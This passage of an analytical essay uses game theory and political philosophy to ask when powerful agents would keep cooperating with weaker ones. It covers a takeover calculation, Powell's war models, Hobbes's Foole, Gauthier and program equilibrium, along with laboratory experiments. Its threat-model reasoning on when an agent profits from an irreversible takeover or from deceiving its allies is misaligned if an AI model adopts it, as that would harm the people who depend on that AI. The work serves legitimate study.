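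The takeover model shows why the condition matters. If G = 0.5 and w = 2 as before, but in each round after the takeover the others have a one-in-ten chance of regaining their old leverage and then holding the agent to 0 forever, the takeover is worth 0.5 + 2δ/(1 − 0.9δ). Agents with δ below about 0.36 still cooperate because the immediate loss from a takeover outweighs the later gain. Those between about 0.36 and 0.90 break off. Those above 0.90 cooperate because they care enough about the eventual defeat. If the others' chance is only one in a hundred, the upper threshold rises to about 0.99. If they have no chance, there is no upper threshold, and every agent with δ above 1/3 breaks off.

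Extreme patience restores cooperation if the others can always recover, however slowly. If they cannot, the takeover leads to an absorbing state, one that the game never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that any one-shot game can be regarded as the first round of a stochastic game with an absorbing state. When a single defection eliminates the other player, later rounds cannot deter it as they can in a repeated game, because nobody is left to respond.

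Cooperation can survive even when a player can make an irreversible move. An agent has strong reason to keep cooperating if an irreversible break would gain it little at first and leave it with only 0.5 a round afterwards. Dutta's theorem guarantees nothing about such games, and the result depends on the payoffs in the state that the players can never leave.

We also should not assign an agent a δ close to 1 merely because it acts quickly. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains that in Dutta's setting, players become more patient while the length of a round and the rate at which states change stay fixed. The wait for a change of state then hardly matters. Shorter rounds also raise δ, but the others need more rounds to recover, so the agent's reasons to stop cooperating stay much the same.

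*A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) extends Dutta's result to long games with a known last round, but adds a requirement. The players must be able to reach an equilibrium payoff that does not depend on the state and, for each player, another equilibrium payoff that is worse for that player. The second part of this requirement fails for an agent that has made itself safe from every worse result.

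### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

The weaker side has been passive so far, but if it also has foresight, it may act while it still can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why wars happen when fighting destroys things and some division of what existed beforehand would have left both sides better off. One explanation is that each side is unsure how strong or determined the other is. Powell sets that aside and asks why two sides that know everything about each other might still fight. His answer is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

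Suppose two states divide 1 in every round, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so that all rounds together are worth 10. If they fight, the war permanently destroys a fifth of what they divide, and the winner takes the rest in every round. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance from the next round on. If the declining state attacks now, it has an 80% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a round, or 6.4 in total.

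If the declining state waits, it can get at most 1 this round, by taking everything. From the next round on, the rising state could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a round by fighting, so it will accept no less. That leaves the declining state at most 0.44 a round, worth 3.96 today. Waiting is worth at most 4.96 in total, less than attacking, so the declining state attacks.

The war leaves the rising state with an expected 1.6, and both states would do better with a split of 7 to the declining state and 3 to the rising one. To deliver the 7, the rising state would have to accept a third of each later round, when it could get 0.56 by fighting. It may sincerely want to promise this today, but both states know it will have no reason to keep the promise.

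Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the waste that peace avoids. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be the total payoffs that the two sides can secure by fighting at time t, and let B be the value of everything there is to divide. Side 1 is the rising one. Peace breaks down if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

In the example, the left side is 5.04 − 1.6 = 3.44 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2. Powell points out that each side's M is its minmax payoff from that time on. M corresponds to w in the earlier model, added up over all later rounds.

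Patience makes this war more likely. With the same figures but δ below about 0.64, the declining state accepts the good round now and the worse ones later. But even very patient states fight only if the shift in power is large enough to meet Powell's condition, Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. If the rising state's chance had gone from 20% to 40%, the left side would have been 0.16 and the right side 0.2, so the states would have stayed at peace at any δ. A rise from 20% to 70% in five equal steps would not have met the condition either.

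This gives the rising state a reason to limit its own growth. If it could prove that its chance of winning would stop at 50%, the declining state would get 6.4 from waiting, exactly what it expects from war. The rising state would get 3.6 instead of 1.6, but it would have difficulty proving that its chance of winning would stop there.

In 1995 James Fearon identified three kinds of commitment problem, one of which was war between a rising and a declining power. Another arises when it pays to strike first. Suppose two equally strong states each have a 65% chance of winning if they attack and a 35% chance if the other attacks, and war again destroys a fifth of what they are dividing. Each then needs at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 a round to refrain from attacking, which makes 1.04 in total, but there is only 1 to share. If attacking raised the chance of winning only to 60%, each would need 0.48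 and peace would be possible. Powell argues that this problem is also a shift in power, since a state that chooses to talk gives the other the chance to strike first.

Fearon's remaining case concerns things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Powell reports that Fearon later found that a state may keep conceding such things without fighting, even when it sees that each concession will lead to another demand. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the stronger side keeps demanding the most that the other would give up rather than fight, and the two never go to war. Fighting can break out when a concession sharply raises one side's chances of winning. Even while peace holds, the weaker side may give up a great deal.

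These wars arise in models where no third party enforces agreements, war settles the dispute permanently, and each side is a single decision maker. If a beaten state could return to take revenge, fighting would secure less and the case for attacking would be weaker. Powell shows that war can become more likely when a side is not a single decision maker, because a ruling faction that expects victory to keep it in office may fight even when its country as a whole would do better to settle.

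### The cost of staying armed

Powell's other mechanism is the expense of deterrence, which may cause peace to break down even when power is not shifting. Suppose two equal states split an income of 1 each round, and each must spend 0.15 of its half on weapons to deter the other. That leaves each with 0.35 to consume. If a war would destroy a fifth of the total income but let the winner take the rest and disarm, the winner would consume 0.8 a round. A very patient state would prefer war, because an even chance of winning is worth 0.4 a round. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

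Suppose instead that war leaves each side with nothing to consume for one round but does no lasting damage. A state with δ above 0.7 is then patient enough to prefer war, with its even chance of consuming 1 in every later round, to consuming 0.35 a round forever in the arms race. A less patient state would accept the arms race. As in the takeover calculation, war brings a loss now and a larger expected payoff later.

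The winner of a war destroys its trading partner, so trade can reverse the result, but only while that partner remains worth trading with. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, a working paper on two countries with rival claims to a resource, weighs that loss against what the winner saves by no longer having to arm. If trade added 0.2 a round to each side's consumption in the last example, peace would be worth 0.55 a round and war at most 0.5, and no amount of patience would make fighting worthwhile.

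Even without open war, concern for the future can increase the waste from conflict. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, analyse a conflict over time in which inefficiency rises with the weight agents give to the future. It also rises with potential growth, the agents' initial resources, and the effectiveness of conflict. Gains made now can make a side stronger later, so a side that cares more about the future has more reason to arm now.

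In a simple, standard model of a contest, two sides can spend more on arms when they care more about the future. They compete for a prize worth V, and each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending on arms. A side that spends a while its rival spends b gets aV/(a + b) − a. It gains from spending more until bV/(a + b)² = 1, and when both sides do this, each spends V/4. If the prize is worth 1 today and brings an advantage worth 2 in the next round, then V = 1 + 2δ, where δ is the weight each side gives to the next round. Each side spends 0.375 at δ = 0.25 and 0.7 at δ = 0.9. They divide the prize equally in both cases, so all of the extra spending is wasted.

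The players in this calculation have no way to reward restraint. If the contest never ended and both sides could always rearm, patient players might keep spending low by threatening to raise it, as the folk theorems suggest. Greater patience is more harmful when an early advantage lasts, or when one side could be eliminated before it could rearm. Dustin Tingley, and separately Michael McBride and Skaperdas, later tested in the laboratory whether people with longer futures fight more in such situations.

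### Easier enforcement, harder bargaining

A long future can delay cooperation even between sides that would certainly keep an agreement. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but a trade or arms treaty can take many forms, some better for one side and some for the other. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) therefore models two states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under its terms, with permanent retaliation for cheating.

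Two states can make one of two deals. The first deal gives them x and 1 − x a year, and the second gives them y and 1 − y, with x greater than y. Until one of them concedes, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year. They discount the future at a rate r, which is close to 0 for a patient state. Waiting may get a state the deal it prefers, but it delays the benefits of having any deal.

Patience helps in the second stage, as the folk theorems would suggest, and it makes a wider range of deals enforceable. In the first stage it makes holding out more attractive, because the better deal will bring benefits for longer and a year's delay matters less. Whenever the states do not settle immediately, the expected delay is

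(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With x = 0.75, y = 0.25 and costs of 0.25 each, the average time to agreement is 0.5/r, where r is the annual discount rate. States that discount at 10% a year take five years on average to agree, and states that discount at 2% take twenty-five.

The longer wait does not leave the states themselves much worse off. More patient states wait longer but mind each year less, so the formula implies that they lose the same share of the discounted gains from cooperation at any r, here one third. Patience therefore does not make them more efficient. Anyone else who suffers from the lack of an agreement and does not share their patience has to live with it for five times as long.

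This result depends on having only two possible deals, with no compromise between them. Fearon accepts that states could usually find deals in between, and suggests that domestic politics may make new offers difficult. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way at once, so a long future does not guarantee a long delay.

Unequal power can shorten bargaining by leaving only one enforceable deal. Fearon calls the state that loses less without cooperation the more powerful one. Suppose there are two possible deals, each giving one state 0.75 and the other 0.25. Cheating brings 1.5 a year until the other side notices, and a fifth of the discounted future passes before it does. If a state loses c without cooperation, it keeps a deal only if its share is at least 0.3 − 0.8c. When c is 0.25, it will keep a deal that gives it 0.25. When c falls to 0, it needs at least 0.3 and would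 cheat on that deal. The weaker state then gains nothing by holding out for that deal, so the powerful state gets the one that gives it 0.75.

Fearon considers only states that lose something by not cooperating, but we can extend the calculation. A state that earned 0.8 a year on its own would need a share of at least 0.94, and neither deal would be enforceable. Fearon argues that states in this position have no incentive to negotiate seriously, since they expect any agreement to collapse. The serious negotiations historians can study will therefore tend to be those where both sides still had enough to lose.

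## Arguments for cooperating with those who cannot retaliate

Long before anyone modelled repeated games, philosophers noticed that the usual reasons for keeping promises apply mainly between people who can help or hurt each other. Some concluded that the powerless have no claim to justice. Others have looked for reasons that would persuade even a selfish agent to cooperate with those who cannot retaliate.

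### Justice between rough equals

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based his political theory on the claim that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others. Hobbes thought that nobody is safe without a government, and that the most reasonable precaution is to subdue as many people as possible until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Everyone would be better off at peace, so each person has reason to give up the freedom to subdue others if everyone else does too, but no reason to give it up alone.

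In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers an objector he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the gain is so large that the cheat can then ignore other people's disapproval and power. His example is seizing a kingdom. In the last section's terms, the Foole is asking about an agent whose w is above 1.

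Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless gamble is unreasonable even if it pays off. He then argues that nobody can survive by his own strength or wit without allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a society only through the other members' mistakes, which he cannot count on. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and if he won, he would teach others to take it from him in the same way.

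This is a good answer for almost any human being, but it assumes that the agent needs allies and cannot reliably fool them. Hobbes himself recognized that someone powerful enough would not need allies. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that if there had been "any man of power irresistible", that man would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes thought that God's right to rule came from such power, not from people's gratitude for their creation. He did have a rule against cruelty, but one of his reasons for it, that needless harm tends to lead to war, does not apply to an irresistible ruler, because nobody can make war on one.

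A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined people living among creatures that could reason but were so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us and they could own nothing against our will. On his account, people keep the rules of justice because they find them useful, and rules protecting these creatures would not be useful to the strong. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures can obey, hand over possessions and resent their position, but that they have no part in the conventions that create rights and get no benefit from them.

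Hume's account leaves the weak better off than Hobbes's does, but only if the strong are humane. Hume knew that their humanity was unreliable. He wrote that Europeans had imagined Native Americans to be powerless against them, and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

Some much later theories kept rough equality as a condition of justice. John Rawls, a twentieth-century political philosopher, based people's claims to justice on their being persons, which seems to make power irrelevant. But he also accepted Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability, as Stark points out in *Contractarianism and cooperation*.

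### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier tried to give the Foole a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that rational agents pursue their own preferences, which need not include concern for others, and argued that they would still do best by becoming disposed to keep their agreements. A "straightforward maximiser" keeps an agreement only when doing so serves its preferences, whereas a "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with anyone it expects to do the same and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, or in the last round of a long one, where the threats that the folk theorems rely on cannot deter defection.

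MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument that, among agents who share a disposition to cooperate, having it brings the highest payoff anyone can get in practice. But these agents have to be able to recognise each other. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that their real intentions show some of the time.

We can calculate how translucent they need to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for one of its own with probability q and loses ℓ, while the other gains 1 + g. In all other cases both sides defect and get 0. Being constrained pays if

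rp − (1 − r)qℓ > rq(1 + g), or p/q > 1 + g + ℓ(1 − r)/r.

If g = ℓ = 0.5 and half the population is constrained, p must be more than twice q. If only one person in ten is constrained, p must be more than six times q. People would have to be very good judges of character only in the second case.

Parfit (2001) objected that it would be even better to appear trustworthy while breaking promises whenever that was advantageous. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this, but his reply depends on how skilled the deceiver is compared with the people judging them. A skilled deceiver among poor judges would have a q close to p, and since the right-hand side of the condition is always above 1, constraint would then never benefit the deceiver. People who can detect each other's lies may still be deceived by a much cleverer agent.

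The formula also depends on some constrained maximisers already existing. Without them, the first one gains nothing and sometimes loses ℓ. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works for a single rational agent entering a population that simply follows rules, but that two rational agents choosing their dispositions will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

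Even if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. The shopkeeper in the earlier example might profit from really being reckless enough to burn down his shop over an apple, but burning it down would still not be sensible. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, notes that this part of Gauthier's theory met the most scepticism and that Gauthier never specified how agents would bind their later choices. An agent that could rewrite its own dispositions might adopt one to get an agreement and drop it afterwards.

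Even if Gauthier was right about all this, his theory would offer little to those with little to contribute, because he derived moral rules from what each side stands to gain. In a 2013 revision, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he measured each side's gain as a share of the most it could have gained from cooperating, and chose the outcome that makes the smallest share as large as possible. In the mill example, the owner and workers together produce 2 a round, and the workers can get nothing alone. If the owner can earn 0.8 alone, cooperation adds 1.2 and each side gets half of that, so the workers receive 0.6. If the owner can earn 1.8 alone, the workers receive 0.1. If the owner can earn 2 alone, there is nothing to gain from cooperating, and the formula divides zero by zero.

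In Gauthier's 1986 theory, nobody can start bargaining from a position gained by making others worse off, so the mill owner could not use the threat of eviction to get better terms. Gauthier argued that people will not reliably comply with an agreement that began in coercion. An owner who does not need the workers' compliance can ignore that argument. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article concludes more generally that a party to such a contract must be able to contribute something, or at least threaten to cause trouble. Severely disabled people, the global poor and animals may therefore have no protection under such a contract.

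### Reputation with third parties

Bystanders may be able to punish mistreatment when the weak cannot. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) examines a model of this kind by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf. People meet in pairs over many rounds, and one person in each pair, the provider, produces a good. An active recipient can accept the share the provider offers or destroy the whole good, while a passive recipient can do nothing. Roles are assigned at random in each round.

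Anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. From then on, other providers offer that person nothing, and active recipients destroy the good whenever that person is the provider, however generous the offer. Passive recipients never have to retaliate, because others do it for them.

Suppose that the good is worth 1, that everyone provides half the time, and that half of all recipients are passive. A provider who keeps everything from a passive recipient gains an extra 0.5 once. How much this costs later depends on the provider's position:

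| Provider's position | Average payoff if innocent | Average payoff if guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes a recipient | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always the provider | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the provider, and nobody can destroy the good | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, any agent with δ of at least two thirds will share with the helpless, so enough patience protects them. In the other rows, no amount of patience does. An agent that never needs anything from others loses nothing by becoming guilty, and if others also can't destroy what it produces, it is better off guilty.

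Eriksson's main objection is that self-interest gives the people who do the punishing no reason to prefer a rule that includes those who will always be passive recipients. Punishers have reason to support the rule because they will all be passive recipients at times, but once they can identify those who will always be passive, they would do better under a rule that left those people out. The inclusive rule could still survive as one equilibrium among many, since nobody gains by being the first to break it while everyone else enforces it. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* similarly accepts Vanderschraaf's model as proof that such a system can protect the vulnerable, and treats whether it must do so as a separate objection.

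Bystanders might also punish out of fear, since an agent that betrays the weak could betray them next. But an agent could be honest with everyone who can hurt it and exploit everyone else, like the used-car salesman who deals honestly with mechanics. Bystanders who understand this policy have little to fear as long as they stay strong. Reputation therefore protects the weak best when powerful bystanders care about them or expect to be weak themselves one day.

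### The chance of meeting someone stronger

However powerful an agent is, it may one day meet a more powerful one. If the more powerful agent treats others as they have treated those weaker than themselves, then sparing the weak is a kind of insurance.

Suppose that the agent gets 1 a round if it takes everything from the weak and 1 − c if it spares them. In each later round a stronger stranger arrives with probability s. With probability m, the stranger rewards mercy, which means that it lets a merciful agent have 1 a round from then on and leaves a merciless one with nothing. Otherwise it treats both the same. Mercy is worth its cost if

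c ≤ mδs/(1 − δ).

If s is one in a thousand and m is one half, an agent with δ = 0.99 would give up about 5% of its income to spare the weak, and one with δ = 0.999 would give up about half. Here greater patience does favour the weak, even if they have no power of their own. Very small probabilities could be enough if sparing the weak costs almost nothing.

Nobody knows the value of m, which has to be the probability that strangers reward mercy minus the probability that they penalize it. Some strangers might treat merciful agents worse, perhaps because those agents had gathered fewer resources to offer. If the two probabilities are equal, mercy is worthless as insurance. The agent could also protect itself by taking everything it can and using it to become harder to overpower, as Hobbes recommended to people who feared their neighbours. The same fear could lead a strong agent either to show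 mercy or to take all it can.

The stranger must also have a reason to reward mercy. If it does so because it fears someone stronger still, the argument works only if no agent is ever sure of being the strongest. An agent that was sure would have no reason to show mercy. The second strongest, expecting no reward from the strongest, would have no reason either, and so on down the ranking, much as cooperation unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. Strangers who dislike cruelty would prevent this, but then the argument depends on their caring about the weak.

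### Agents that reason alike

If two copies of the same program play a single prisoner's dilemma, both will make the same choice, so each could reason that it will get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), avoid that dispute by having two people each choose a policy for an agent. The agents see only a number that measures, with some noise, how different the two policies are. In one example, cooperating gives the other agent 3 and defecting gives the agent itself 1, which is our usual game with g = ℓ = 0.5. Each policy is a threshold, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent cooperates if the number is no higher than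 its threshold.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one person lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9, that agent defects 20% of the time, which raises the person's payoff by 0.2. But the gap of 0.1 makes the other agent defect 10% of the time, which lowers that payoff by 0.3. So neither person gains from a small change like this, and cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game lasts only one round. Cooperation was harder to reach when the researchers trained neural networks to play a more complex game. Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting, and they became partly cooperative only after they were trained to cooperate with copies of themselves.

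Similarity of this kind does little to protect the weak. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can support only outcomes that give each player at least the minmax payoff, so it gives a strong agent no reason to accept less than it could secure by force. They also prove that the best equilibrium treats both players equally under certain conditions, one of which is that the game is symmetric. A strong agent deciding whether to spare a weak one is not in a symmetric game. The weak agent has no matching choice to make, so the strong agent may have no similar choice to compare with its own.

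Two agents that think alike might protect whichever of them turns out weaker. Suppose a coin toss will make one of them strong, and the strong one can then either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the other. Before the toss, a shared policy of giving is worth 1.5 to each on average, and a policy of taking is worth 0.5. After the toss, the strong one loses 1 by giving and gets nothing back, so it will give only if it sticks to the policy it would have chosen before the toss. Some decision theorists think a rational agent would do this. But most powerful agents never faced such a toss, and the argument applies to them only if there is a reason for an agent that has always been strong to act as if it had faced one.

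### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs could be much more transparent to each other than people are. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing a line, because any change makes the other program defect.

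A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program contains even an extra space, so later researchers looked for more forgiving programs. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Another cooperates with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise runs the other program to see how it would respond, then copies the result. A program that always defected against this one would get 1.5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15, compared with 1 for always cooperating.

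Being able to read each other's code replaces the later rounds of a repeated game, because each program can respond to a defection before it happens. But a program can respond only with the power its owner has. As in repeated games, an equilibrium must give each player at least its minmax payoff, so if the mill owner earns 1 a round from the machines whatever the workers do, reading the workers' program gives the owner no new reason to share. Each agent must also be able to read the other's code, because if only the strong agent can, the weak agent cannot make its cooperation depend on what the strong one will do.

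Readable code would be most useful before one side becomes too strong for the other to attack. If Powell's rising state could show the other side a program that committed it to settling for less later, and that nobody could alter afterwards, both would avoid the war. The rising state would have a selfish reason to do this only while the other side could still attack.

### Caring about the weak for their own sake

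An agent may spare the weak because it does not want them to suffer. Suppose that it could gain x a round by taking everything from them, that they would lose L a round, and that it gives their payoff weight a relative to its own. It spares them if aL ≥ x, a condition that does not depend on threats, allies or strangers. If the agent would gain little and the weak would lose a great deal, a little care is enough. With x = 0.02 and L = 1, the agent needs a weight of only one fiftieth, whereas cooperation in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of about two thirds.

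The condition does not depend on patience either. If the same gain and loss recur every round, counting the whole future multiplies both sides by 1/(1 − δ), which cancels out. When a is 0, the agent takes everything at any δ. A longer horizon gives an agent more reason to pursue what it already values, but does not change what it values.

Hume argued in *Sources of Morals* that reason can show us what an action will lead to, but that we need some feeling for human happiness to prefer a helpful result to a harmful one. A torturer, for example, has to understand pain about as well as a nurse does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis similarly holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal. *General purpose intelligence* defends this thesis against the common assumption that a clever enough machine would work out the right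 morality and act on it. The paper aims only to make people who hold that assumption argue for it instead of taking it for granted.

Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant argue that rationality itself requires respect for persons, including those who can offer nothing in return. If they are right, the powerful, whatever their goals, have a reason to spare the weak. But an agent gains power by being good at getting what it wants, and it could be very good at that without being rational in Kant's sense. Railton suggests that intelligence and ethical sensitivity share a source, which would answer this objection if it were true of all minds. But his suggestion is an account of how humans became intelligent, so it may not hold for minds that developed differently.

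If an agent cares about the weak, its intelligence and patience can help them. A clever agent will be better at finding out what they need, and a patient one will protect them far into the future. It will also have reason to maintain its concern for them, because it can foresee that they would suffer if that concern faded. However, the weak would still be in the position of Hume's creatures, and would keep what they have only as long as the strong agent wanted them to.

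## Laboratory experiments on long horizons and intelligence

According to the folk theorems, patient players can cooperate, but they can also defect forever. Economists have tried to find out which they do by paying students to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### A die in place of patience

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó used a four-sided die for the random draw that stands in for δ. After each round, a student monitor rolled it in front of everyone to decide whether the game continued. If the chance of another round is 0.75, a player reaches the second round with probability 0.75 and the third with probability 0.75², or about 0.56. A payoff of 1 in every round is therefore worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 on average, the same as for a player with δ = 0.75 in an endless game. The average number of rounds is also 4.

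The two sums are equal only for players who care about their average winnings and ignore risk. Players also have to understand the odds, and most seem to. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when students estimated how long such games would last, 71% gave the exact average for δ = 0.5 and 56% for δ = 0.75.

The first experiments of this kind gave the theory little support. When Roth and Murnighan raised the probability of another round from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. In their follow-up study five years later, first-round cooperation was higher at 0.5 than at 0.895. But their students played against a programmed opponent, played only one repeated game at each probability, and were not paid in proportion to the points they won.

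Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play against each other for money. For 198 of them, die rolls determined how long each game lasted. These students played up to ten games at each value of δ, always with a new partner, and were paired so that nothing a student did in one game could affect later partners. After the first three games at each value, students cooperated about 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% at δ = 0.5 and 38% at δ = 0.75.

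To test whether people cooperate more simply because a game is longer, regardless of whether anyone can punish them at the end, Dal Bó had the other 192 students play games of known length. In games of exactly four rounds, the average length at δ = 0.75, they cooperated 35% of the time in the first round, compared with 46% in games whose length depended on a die roll. In the fourth round, the rates were 11% and 35%. Students who knew that no later round was coming behaved much as they did in one-shot games.

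Dal Bó also compared two very similar sets of payoffs. The grim-trigger condition requires a δ of at least 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. A theory that assumes perfectly rational players thus correctly predicted which set would produce more cooperation, although 19% is still far from full cooperation.

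### What experience changes

Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They fitted a statistical model to the first round of each repeated game. For g = ℓ = 0.5, it gives these cooperation rates:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
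| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

A much longer future raises cooperation by only about 14 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. The figure for the fifteenth game is based on fewer people because many sessions were shorter. Roth and Murnighan found a weak effect because their students had almost no chance to learn.

About half of these students began by cooperating, even when δ was far too low to make this pay. They then learned to stop where cooperation did not pay and to continue where it did. Contrary to the popular argument about clever agents, they did not work out at the start that cooperation pays when the future is long.

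They learned, in part, how other people behave. A student whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, usually with somebody else. Students were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game that by chance lasted fifteen rounds instead of five, although the length of one game does not affect the length of the next. So two groups of equally patient people could develop different habits because of a few early encounters.

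In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to forecast each other's moves. The forecasts were generally accurate, and players expected behaviour to develop differently when the game had a known end. But players differed widely in their beliefs about the strategy their partner was following.

### Why being an equilibrium is not enough

By the seventh game in the pooled data, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. The equilibrium condition matters, but about half the players defected even when it was met. Results also varied widely among games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as the three below show. The third column uses the earlier calculation to show how sure a player must be that the partner is using grim trigger.

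| δ | Payoffs | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, seventh game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.875 | g = 0.33, ℓ = 0.33 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.875 | g = 0.5, ℓ = 3.5 | 35% | About a third |
| 0.75 | g = 1, ℓ = 8 | 80% | 5% or less |

The first two games have the same δ and similar temptations to defect, but differ mainly in how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. Even where players needed less than 50% confidence that the other would cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile, only 63% cooperated by the fifteenth game. In many of these games, patient players did not settle on the best available equilibrium.

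Students who cooperated mostly used the kinds of threat that the theory relies on. Grim trigger, tit for tat and constant defection account for most behaviour in nearly all treatments where researchers identified strategies. Threats also work only if the partner will still be there to carry them out. John Duffy and Jack Ochs found 55% cooperation at δ = 0.9 when partners stayed together, but 6% when players changed partners after every round.

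Concern for the partner seems to explain little of this cooperation. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Players were more likely to defect in the last round, and few cooperated then even if they knew that the other player had. Anna Dreber and colleagues had students play repeated games and also divide money with someone who had no say in the split. Students who gave more away were more cooperative only in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, which suggests that generosity matters mainly when self-interest gives no reason to cooperate.

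### When everyone knows the last round

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction predicts defection from the start, but people often cooperate for most of the game. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether practice brings people closer to the prediction. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five of these studies and reports a new experiment at New York University, where students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds each.

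In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, students cooperated more in the first round as they gained experience, reaching a rate close to 90%, but less in the last round. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to a change in how students play. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting, often for no obvious reason. With practice, they settle on cooperating until some chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and defecting from then on. Stray early defections disappear, so cooperation in the first few rounds goes up.

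But once people play this way, each has a reason to defect a little sooner, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round five is to defect from round four. In the new experiment and in every earlier one that Embrey and colleagues examined, the first defection moved earlier with experience once the stray moves had gone. The students were slowly discovering backward induction by trial and error, about one round at a time. In the eight-round games, cooperation dropped sharply after six rounds at first, and after four or five by the end of the session. Simulations based on how the students learned suggest that some cooperation could survive much more practice.

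People seem to cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain from it. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people cannot reason backward from the last round through so many steps. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing an eight-round game that had a strong temptation to defect with a four-round game that had a weaker one. They chose the payoffs so that a player needed about 40% confidence in the partner to cooperate in either game. If the number of steps were the reason, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation, but first-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. Players who could reason backward more easily might therefore cooperate just as much at first, though they would presumably also learn to defect sooner.

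### Groups sorted by intelligence

Experience helped students to cooperate when the future was long, so we might expect quicker learners to cooperate more. Jones (2008) found early evidence of this by comparing experiments at different universities. Cooperation rose by 5% to 8% for every 100-point increase in a university's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But students at different universities differ in many other ways, as Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2015) pointed out in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They therefore sorted students at a single university, Warwick in England, by their results on a reasoning test.

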